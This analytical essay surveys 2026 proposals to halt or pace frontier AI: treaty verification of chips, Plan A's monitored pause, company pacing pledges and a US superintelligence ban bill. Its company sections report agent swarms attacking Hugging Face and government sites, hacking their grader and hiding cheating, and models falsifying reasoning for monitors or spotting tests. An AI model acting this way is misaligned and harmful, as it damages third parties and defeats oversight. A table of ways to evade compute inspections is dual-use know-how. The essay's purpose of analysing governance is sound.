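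Rival governments have accepted similar checks before. Under the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other where their strategic weapons were, and the treaty led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. A 1987 treaty on shorter-range missiles let inspectors wait outside former missile factories and weigh, or sometimes X-ray, the vehicles that left. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with seals, sensors and over 1,400 cameras. Taiwan never joined the treaty that those inspections are based on but admits the inspectors under a separate agreement, which could be a model for inspecting its chip factories.

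The 1963 test ban didn't cover underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. An AI treaty written on the same principle would ban only large training runs, since small ones are hard to detect.

### Checking what the chips are doing

The draft lets people keep using existing AI, so inspectors have to tell whether chips are running an old model or training a new one, which is much harder than counting the chips.

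One method is to record what every chip does and show that too little time is unaccounted for to fit a forbidden run. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours. If the operator can't account for 4% of those chip-hours, inspectors can't rule out a violation. At a site with 100,000 chips, the figure is 0.4%.

Another method makes large training runs impractical instead of detecting them. During training, chips constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust the model, while chips running a finished chatbot mostly send out text. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but allow only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still serve customers, but it couldn't usefully join a large training run.

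| Method | What it can detect or prevent | Availability | How a cheat might beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, cameras and seals | Chips leaving a declared site | Now | Use chips that nobody declared |
| Satellite images and electricity data | Secret sites with about 10,000 chips or more | Now | Use many small sites |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret chips, training or research | Now | Employ a small, loyal team |
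| Slow outside connections | Training across many groups of chips | Needs minor changes to existing equipment | Rewire the site, or find training methods that exchange less data |
| Repeating a sample of the recorded work | False records | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Leave chip-hours out of the records |
| Signals that show a chip's location | Chips that have moved | Weaker versions within months, secure ones in two to five years | Extract the chip's secret key and fake the signal |
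| A tamper-resistant processor attached to each chip | False claims about the chip's work | Under two years to design and test one version | Break the processor's security |

Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that most of the methods they studied needed years of development. Their main reason for optimism was that inspectors with enough physical access can often do without the missing technology. But governments may not want a rival's inspectors in their military data centres, so this technically simple solution may be politically very difficult. The draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites. If no method gives enough assurance, the operator has to switch the chips off, which inspectors can easily confirm.

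One important assumption in the draft is also out of date. Scher and colleagues assumed that the models of August 2025 weren't capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence, so inspectors could focus mainly on training. By June 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. Under an agreement signed now, inspectors would probably also have to monitor what existing models do, and Scher and colleagues don't know how difficult that would be.

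### What happens to a country that cheats

Much of the evidence against a secret state project would come from spies and informants. Member countries would keep using their own intelligence services and promise not to interfere with one another's satellites. They would also have to protect whistleblowers and their families from retaliation and offer them asylum. The drafters hope that people inside a secret project would be afraid of superintelligence and report the project.

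Members could request a challenge inspection of a suspected site. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the drafters modelled this procedure, is stricter because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it. A refusal would look suspicious and might end the deal.

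An accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, even if the country never joined. The attacker would have to announce what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and the other members would agree not to retaliate.

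Those threats are credible against a small country, but carrying them out against the United States or China could mean war between nuclear powers. The council also couldn't formally find either country in violation without that country's own vote. Each would probably comply mainly because it knew that the other would resume training if it detected cheating.

### Ending the halt

The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have been solving problems for years and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong protection against misuse and a cautious international project to build the technology. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. These conditions are more specific than the statement's demand for scientific consensus, but Scher and colleagues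 don't specify how many years of success would be enough. The restrictions would stay in place until the United States and China both agreed to lift them.

A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Before leaving, it would have to destroy its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or move them out of its territory. A superpower seems unlikely to do this after deciding that the agreement endangers it. The drafters concede that sanctions didn't stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the nuclear treaty. They mention a stronger option, in which American and Chinese officials install switches that let either country permanently shut down the other's chips.

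### Better algorithms and limits on research

Limits on compute become weaker as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, a secret project that needs 10,000 H100s today will need only about 100 in four years, too few for satellite images to reveal. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate cited in the draft, the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

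The draft therefore restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on distributed training and on more efficient AI chips. Members would have to bar anyone from funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited parts of this research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

A ban on AI research is easier to enforce than it sounds, because few people have the relevant skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to progress. Officials could interview these researchers and track where they work. American and Chinese auditors could also work inside organisations that used to do AI research. However, a few people working on an unusual idea with ordinary computers might escape notice.

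Banning publications and lessons restricts speech, which the United States has done before. Since 1946, information about making nuclear weapons has been secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from explaining the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the law is constitutional. A ban on AI research would be harder to justify, since a better training method can also improve translation software or medical tools. The best defence of the ban is that a long halt without it would eventually require monitoring home computers, which would be worse. A halt of a year or two would need the ban much less.

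### Plan A lets development continue under inspection

The AI Futures Project takes nearly the opposite approach to research in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario that it calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". The plan would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), but wouldn't halt progress until 2035:

- **2029:** the United States and China agree to control AI development jointly.
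- **Early 2030s:** companies train stronger models under a ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise together.
- **2035:** development pauses when AI reaches the level of the best human experts.
- **2040:** development restarts, if researchers have learned to make such systems trustworthy.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains the inspections in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would control the supply of new chips, trace the old ones and move nearly all of them to "whitesites", data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. The authors expect the tracing to find 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring technology would take another one to two years to develop. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimate that the monitoring hardware would cost under $10 billion initially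 and add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

Companies would keep training models and serving customers but would have to publish nearly everything about their training. Kokotajlo argues that outsiders could then spot unsafe practices and find out what values a company is giving its AI. Other companies and countries would also catch up, so no single company or government would control the most powerful systems.

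During the pause, the AIs would do most of the alignment research. Guards would search everyone entering or leaving the data centres, and the outside connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour. Alexander concedes that none of this would contain a superintelligence, so development has to stop before one is built. Once researchers are very sure the AIs are trustworthy, governments would give the AIs the final say over nuclear weapons, and people would continue to make ordinary policy.

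Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers". In the scenario, AI capabilities are paused, but the economy still grows so fast that only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036, and everyone receives a share of the wealth.

The plan also tries to limit the compute overhang. If the agreement collapsed, governments would destroy the data centres built since it began, so that nobody could race with far more compute than before. But the two countries would trust each other least at that point, and each would have a strong reason to keep its own data centres.

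Some readers objected to publishing the research. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement feared that somebody would publish a method for building superhuman AI on modest hardware, which data centre inspections could not stop. An author replied that the plan tries to slow progress in algorithms in other ways. Secrecy would also make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Another commenter pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew such a method, each could use it without the other noticing. Because publication would spread a dangerous method to everyone and secrecy would leave it with the two governments most able to exploit it, the best solution is not to discover it during the agreement.

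*Additional research for Plan A* suggests that a version that relied on limiting compute rather than slowing algorithms would be easier to enforce. A commenter who favours this version guessed that it could often delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years.

### Plan S and the chips nobody finds

The scenario also contains a stricter option called Plan S, which would hold AI development back for decades without first letting it approach human level. Some supporters hope to gain more than 25 years. In one variant, governments would dismantle the chip supply chain. One Plan A author called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better", although the group worked it out in much less detail than Plan A.

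Plan S and the MIRI draft share one clear safety advantage, which is that nobody has to control billions of expert-level AIs while those AIs work on alignment. But if a government hid some chips, that would weaken both designs more than Plan A.

Suppose a country has a million H100s and hides 1.5% of them, the share that Plan A expects inspectors to miss. Those 15,000 chips could match the largest training runs of 2025 in about 11 weeks. Under Plan A, a secret project using them would matter little at first, because the legal projects would have much more compute and better models. If the rest of the world had stopped developing AI, the secret project could take the lead.

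Plan A calculates that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from the hidden chips. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about secret projects, and team members had different intuitions while writing. This estimate deserves much more research because the choice between the plans partly depends on it. How long any agreement could stay enforceable is a separate calculation, but hidden chips are one reason Plan A doesn't propose a fifty-year pause.

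### Who would sign?

Scher and colleagues acknowledged that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept a halt, but expected that to change if leaders came to understand the danger. Plan A puts the chance that something like it happens at 5 to 20%, and Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it does. One reader in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* doubted that such a strange document would persuade policymakers.

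China may be easier to persuade than the United States because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie, while the United States would give up its lead. Kokotajlo answers that AI endangers its owner far more than nuclear weapons do, because nuclear weapons don't attack the country that built them. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese developers rely heavily on American advances, so he expects them to slow down too. If he is right, the United States would lose less of its lead by pausing alone than the six-month estimate suggests.

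In September 2026, world leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their call and asked for practical solutions. Dario Amodei had also called for a coordinated slowdown that month, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026).

On 29 September, organisations working on digital rights, labour, the environment and other causes demanded an immediate global moratorium. The demand had more than 60 supporters, according to the headline of Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reprints the statement. The signatories worry about extinction and about harms they believe are already happening, such as fraud, surveillance and the loss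 of entry-level jobs.

Their moratorium would stop the development, deployment and sale of "frontier AI", which they define as advanced or autonomous models that could cause severe or widespread harm to people. That is broader than the MIRI draft, which lets people keep using today's models. The statement also asks investors to stop financing frontier AI, a form of pressure that needs no treaty. The moratorium would last until five conditions were met:

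- independent experts assess and certify models before release, including ways to contain them and shut them down
- companies disclose their safety spending, serious incidents and failed tests
- companies must prevent harm to people and the environment, and both they and their executives are legally liable
- governments prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including runaway self-improvement
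- strict controls apply to AI in critical sectors such as health and finance

Governments could meet most of these conditions by passing laws and setting up regulators, without waiting for a breakthrough in alignment. The moratorium therefore has a more realistic end than the halt in the MIRI draft, although the most dangerous systems would remain banned. But the statement sets no compute threshold, and companies and regulators would argue about which models its definition covers. It calls on governments to negotiate a binding agreement, which would need rules much like those in the MIRI draft.

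Governments could start with smaller steps that don't commit them to a halt. Scher and colleagues suggest hotlines between American and Chinese officials, joint declarations on AI, and advance notice of large training runs. They also want governments to record where AI chips are and pay for research on verification. Recording chip locations is the most urgent step, because each year without records adds to the number of chips that inspectors would later have to find.

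## AI companies and their staff ask for a slower pace

Until 2026, most demands for a halt came from outside the AI companies. That year their employees and chief executives also began asking for a slower pace, mainly because AI was doing much of the work of building AI and because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task.

### How much of Anthropic's work Claude does

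On 4 June 2026, Anthropic gave the first reason for a slower pace. In *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reported that by May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark said that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

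A March poll of 130 research staff gave a lower figure. The median respondent said they could produce about four times as much with Anthropic's best model as without AI. The company suspected this was still somewhat too high, partly because the evaluation group METR had found that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Building a frontier model also takes research, which means choosing experiments, running them and working out what to try next. Claude got better at all three but remained much stronger at running experiments than at choosing them.

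| Task | Result in 2025 | Result in spring 2026 | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a small training program run faster | 3 times as fast (May) | 52 times as fast | People set the goal and the correctness checks |
| Complete open-ended programming tasks | About 26% success (late in the year) | 76% success | Claude also judged whether the work had succeeded |
| Suggest a better next step than a researcher had chosen | 51% of cases (November) | 64% of cases | In every case, the researcher had taken a detour |

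On a separate set of cases where the researcher had chosen well, Claude's suggestion was better only about 20% of the time.

In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

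The work that people still do limits how much AI can speed up a project. Suppose AI does 80% of a project eight times as fast as people did, and people do the other 20% at their old speed. The project takes 0.2 + 0.8/8 = 0.3 of its former time, so it goes about 3.3 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would make it only five times as fast. Anthropic had already run into this limit, because engineers couldn't review code as quickly as Claude wrote it. If the human share fell to 5%, the limit would rise to 20 times, and if it fell to zero, the speed would depend on computing power.

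Favaro and Clark called that last case full recursive self-improvement. It hadn't happened and they didn't think it was inevitable, but they worried that the rare faults in today's models could compound as each model built the next.

Most of these figures come from the company that sells Claude, and outsiders can't easily check them, but METR's measurements support the general trend. The length of the software tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate had been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier.

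### A pause if the others pause too

Favaro and Clark wanted the world to be able to slow or briefly pause frontier AI so that society and alignment research could catch up. They wrote that if other developers near the frontier stopped and everyone could verify it, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause". This was a forecast rather than a promise. In February, Anthropic had dropped its earlier promise to pause.

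They thought a meaningful pause would need companies in several countries to stop together, as well as rules about what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. One company could stop alone immediately, but they expected this mostly to change which company was ahead. Anthropic committed to researching verification and to bringing policymakers and other companies together.

Anthropic asked only for the means to arrange an industry-wide pause, but some coverage made this sound like a demand for an immediate halt. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, wrote that the company was urging such a pause.

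### The attack on Hugging Face

The second reason became public in July, when news broke that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the group's success. The agents also tried to hack the grader that scored them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small.

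The attempt to break into the grader is probably the most informative detail. Developers train agents partly by rewarding them for passing tests. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, explains that more capable systems become better at earning the reward by cheating, including by getting around safety measures. The attempt was an extreme form of this. It was also an unplanned failure, whereas much of the earlier evidence came from tests researchers designed to provoke bad behaviour.

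Amodei thought that agents as misaligned as these but more capable could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of such agents might take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That forecast is a guess, but the incident shows that the damage was small partly because the agents' abilities were limited.

It is less clear how much the incident shows about other companies. If OpenAI's containment was unusually poor, OpenAI could fix it while everyone else carried on. Amodei rejected the idea that the problem was limited to OpenAI, because similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026), a statement by a US congressman, also blamed models from OpenAI and Anthropic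 for attacks on real organisations.

OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company moved resources to safety work. It paused training again in September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing other incidents from the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes two of these incidents. In one, agents found developer keys and used them to get data from the US Department of Education, though all of it was already public. In the other, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being told to.

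The harm was trivial, so the second pause suggests that OpenAI had become more willing to stop. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which left the decision to its own judgement. It also expected to pause again.

### What the employees requested

Employees of competing AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted the option of slowing development later rather than an immediate pause. They argued that no company or country can slow development alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

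More than 1,300 people had signed by 4 August. The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* lists senior leaders among them, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the effort. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios.

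The statement is good evidence that people at rival companies shared the concern, but weaker evidence that they would accept a slowdown, because signing required nothing of their employers and governments would have to do the work. Zvi Mowshowitz strongly endorsed the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

### What would anyone do with the extra time?

Amodei went further on 12 September and wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. He still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have done little with the time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compared studying their alignment to trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

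He described current models as an almost endless source of insight into how to build AI well and what goes wrong. He believed researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and they spent that time on alignment. Companies would use the time to align and protect their models, outside evaluators would check the work, and the public would have longer to decide how to use the technology.

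His argument about alignment research is plausible. Nobody could have studied a swarm like OpenAI's in 2023, and compute overhang also cancels out less of a late pause. But the pause proposed in the 2023 letter was meant for building institutions as well as for research. Governments could have created regulators and audit rules without a more capable model to study, and companies had no technical barrier to admitting outside evaluators that year. Amodei was asking for much the same institutions three years later, when there was less time to build them.

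AI models may also become harder to learn from. Researchers told Axios that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. If that gets worse, a year of research soon would teach researchers more than a year spent on later models.

### Evaluators, democracies, then the world

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order.

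The first is embedded evaluators, outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access to an AI company. They would check that staff follow the promised safety practices, and they would report incidents and help assess alignment. Their work would cover training as well as finished models, so they could notice a problem before the company had a product to sell. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step and called on governments to require it of other companies.

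Embedded evaluators could help establish what a company is using its chips for, which chip inspections leave open. A satellite can show that a data centre is running, but someone inside the company is much better placed to see whether it has started a forbidden training run or is using a new model for research. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. Unlike a bank, though, a company that invites evaluators in can send them away unless a law says otherwise.

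In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support. Competition law had already been an obstacle to coordinated pausing in 2023.

The third step is for the United States and other democracies to seek agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance. He wanted to keep export controls on China meanwhile. The controls could help the United States slow down without losing its lead, but they also give China a reason to suspect that an agreement is really meant to keep it behind.

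Rivals, including Altman and Elon Musk, welcomed the proposal but made no matching commitments. The day before it appeared, Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Altman had discussed with staff a voluntary pause coordinated with other companies. In November, Altman told the UN Security Council that developers should defer training unless they can make an "extremely strong case" for human control, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026). This standard puts the burden of proof on developers, as the 2023 letter did.

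Later that month, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" while placing limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In *AI*, a newsletter on the industry, Parekh (2026) noted that OpenAI did not specify a government role, a waiting period or a means of enforcement.

### Five principles for a law

Amodei was more specific about enforcement. On 30 November, the same day as OpenAI's essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five parts, which Parekh summarises in more detail:

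- **Risk assessment:** companies assess every frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing:** government agencies, or testers they license, check for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of control. The government can block a training run as well as a release.
- **Embedded evaluators:** outsiders inside each company check that its safety practices work as described.
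- **Speed limits:** the law restricts how quickly companies can use new models to build better ones, to prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- **Pacing:** a qualified agency blocks models that reach set levels of capability without matching safety and security.

In September Amodei had also considered limiting the compute that companies spend on capabilities research. He came to prefer capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. But thresholds depend on tests, and a model might recognise that it is being tested. Compute limits don't have this weakness.

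Parekh argued that the second and fifth principles together come close to requiring a licence to train, since an agency could stop a training run even without an imminent risk. Anthropic's October proposal would have let officials block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk. If Parekh is right, Amodei's position became considerably stricter within two months.

Yet Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

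This is hard to reconcile with the June essay, in which his company wanted the option of a temporary pause. The two positions are consistent if he meant that a general halt is undesirable now but that an agency should be able to halt particular projects. The fifth principle would give an agency that power. It would also hold every company to roughly the if-then commitment that Anthropic had stopped making unilaterally.

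### The charge of self-interest

Critics have suspected Anthropic's motives for years. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means shaping rules to suit the company they are supposed to restrain. A large company can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than a start-up can, and any rule that slows all companies equally keeps the leading one ahead.

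The timing added to the suspicion. Anthropic published the June essay while preparing to go public, and the November essay less than two weeks after its stock-market debut. A warning that a product may soon improve itself can also advertise the product to investors. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, found "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in the June essay.

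In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race, had just finished two profitable quarters, and was describing a potential market of $30 trillion. He thought people should take Amodei's warning seriously enough to stop trusting Amodei with so much power.

Karpf's point is stronger than the claim that the warnings are insincere, because even a sincere executive can be wrong about when to stop, and shareholders make stopping harder. This supports outside control, which Amodei's legislative principles would provide. The case for slowing down also doesn't rest on Amodei's word alone. The worst incident happened at OpenAI, which had strong reasons not to want it, and METR investigated it.

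OpenAI may also have had a practical reason to slow down. Siddiqui reported that the company was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Less training could free up chips for customers, though that doesn't show the shortage caused the pause.

Campaigners for a global moratorium think pacing isn't enough. One or two extra years would achieve little if alignment takes 30, as Yudkowsky thought it easily could. State lawmakers took a position in between, in a call published by the New York State Assembly that asked companies to work together until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken capabilities. This at least sets an exit condition, though nobody has a common scale for measuring the two.

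President Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and would stay there.

### Staff who doubt that their models can be released

By November, some employees had become more worried than their leaders sounded. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, these models had been difficult and perhaps impossible to contain or control. Some insiders thought researchers could solve this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

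Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. That would protect the public from misuse but would do little about recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the company. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Anonymous sources who talk to a reporter may be more worried than their colleagues, so we can't tell from the report how common these doubts are. But the sources have seen models that outsiders haven't, and some feared that executives would put profit before safety. Their testimony is a good reason to embed evaluators in both companies quickly, since the evaluators could check it.

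### What the companies had done by December

The companies had done more than critics sometimes allow, but almost all of it depended on their own decisions.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who decides or checks |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses in OpenAI's training | Done, in July and September | OpenAI |
| Delay to pretraining of Anthropic's next model | Done, at least six weeks | Anthropic |
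| Pause in general release of Anthropic's new advanced models | Done | Anthropic |
| Embedded evaluators | Begun at Anthropic; the White House Accord advocated similar steps elsewhere | Outside evaluators, by invitation |
| Wait before new models help with capabilities research | 14 days, announced by Anthropic as an experiment | Anthropic |
| Shared limits on the rate of progress | Proposed | Nobody yet |
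| Law based on the five principles | Proposed | Congress |
| Coordination between the United States and China | Agreement to share information on AI dangers, but not to slow down | The two governments |

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed pretraining mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment work. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is a real commercial disadvantage, which makes the accusation that it was purely marketing less convincing. But six weeks is only about a ninth of the extra year that he had said would greatly reduce the risk.

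The 14-day wait will probably delay progress by less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model makes research 20% faster, two weeks without it delay later results by about 2.3 days. If it doubles the pace, the delay is 7 days. The rule therefore delays progress more when self-improvement is faster, which is when a speed limit matters most, but the delay can never exceed two weeks per model.

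Amodei said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The AI Futures Project's proposal suggests nine months, which is about 20 times as long. If a model doubles the pace of research, a nine-month wait would delay later results by four and a half months.

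## Bills, government orders and lawsuits to stop development

Most of the slowdowns at AI companies in 2026 were voluntary. The clearest exception came in June, when the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models for almost three weeks. In September two members of Congress introduced a bill that would go much further, and in November a group of nonprofits asked a California court to stop five companies from developing stronger models.

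### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would stop

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. Despite the bill's name, most of its immediate effects would come from clauses about weaker systems.

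| Clause | What it would stop or require | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Nobody may build or deploy it | No end date |
| Ban on "precursor" traits | Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one listed trait | No end date |
| Pause on advanced AI | Work stops on systems that take 10²⁵ or more operations to train | When a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its full staff and clear rules |
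| Licensing | Companies that build or sell advanced AI need a charter, must submit plans before development and need approval before public release | No end date |

The sponsors narrowed the definition of superintelligence between the announcement and the bill. The summary that Sanders and Casar released on 3 September covered systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill instead covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. It also covers a system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

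That change could matter for models already on sale. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to be AGI. If he was right, Astra probably met the summary's definition but might not meet the bill's, because a model can match people without surpassing them.

It is also unclear which people a system has to beat. Suppose an AI does better than a typical adult at 70 out of 100 mental tasks and better than the best specialist at 20. It is superintelligent compared with the typical adult, but not compared with the specialist. A court would also have to decide which tasks to count, and whether an AI beats people at a task if it sometimes fails badly.

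President Trump added to the confusion in September when he told the United Nations that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. An executive order then told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for AI in general, though it did not change the legal definition, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). A voter who follows the government's usage could easily take a ban on superintelligence to mean a ban on all AI.

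### Would the bill outlaw today's models?

The ban on precursor traits is the most far-reaching part of the bill. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that a precursor is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill lists six. The table compares five of them with what is known about current models.

| Trait | Evidence from current models | Do they have it? |
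|---|---|---|
| Can automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development | Claude writes most of Anthropic's code and runs some experiments | Very probably |
| Can get around restrictions to hack into computers | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Yes |
| Can deceive humans | The same agents tried to hide their cheating | Yes |
| Can help with the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Since 2025 Anthropic has been unable to show that the risk from its best models is low | Possibly |
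| Can modify its own functions | Claude helps to build its successors, which may not count as modifying itself | Unclear |

The sponsors' press release in September said that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason, a libertarian magazine, concludes that by the sponsors' own account the bill would outlaw what frontier companies make today. This seems right, because the most capable general-purpose models have at least two of the traits the bill covers. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he hoped that the technology would bring medical breakthroughs. His claim can also be true, because a program that only reads X-rays has none of those traits.

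The clause could also cover systems far less capable than frontier models. It defines systems by what they can do, so a small model that someone downloaded years ago might count if it can deceive people. Because the clause covers possession, the owner would then be breaking the law as well as the developer. A court might interpret the traits more narrowly to avoid this result, but the sponsors could prevent it more reliably by adding a minimum level of capability or compute.

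Sanders and Casar want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that they expect companies to repair their models rather than delete them. Developers might be able to remove some capabilities, for example by training a model to refuse questions about weapons, though such training may only hide the capability. Removing the capacity to speed up AI research would be much harder, because most of it is ordinary skill at programming and running experiments, which many customers pay for.

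If current frontier models are illegal anyway, the pause and the licences matter much less. A charter can't make a banned system legal, and a company that waited for the department's rules might still not be allowed to build anything as capable as the models it sold in 2026.

### A pause that ends when an agency is ready

The bill's pause would start immediately and apply to any system that takes at least 10²⁵ operations to train. The largest training runs of 2025 probably used more than ten times as many. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The MIRI treaty draft would set its main limit at 10²⁴. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, developers could match a 2025 model that took 10²⁶ operations while staying below the bill's threshold a little over two years later.

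The condition for ending the pause concerns the regulator, so nobody has to show that AI has become safer. This is easier to verify than a scientific consensus, but it gives a lot of power to whoever appoints the staff. A president who disliked the law could fill the department with people who would write weak rules within weeks, and one who wanted to prolong the pause could leave posts empty.

New regulators can take a long time to start work. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but it opened a year later and got its first director only in January 2012. A cabinet department with few people who understand frontier models could easily take longer, so a pause of two years or more is plausible even if everyone acts in good faith.

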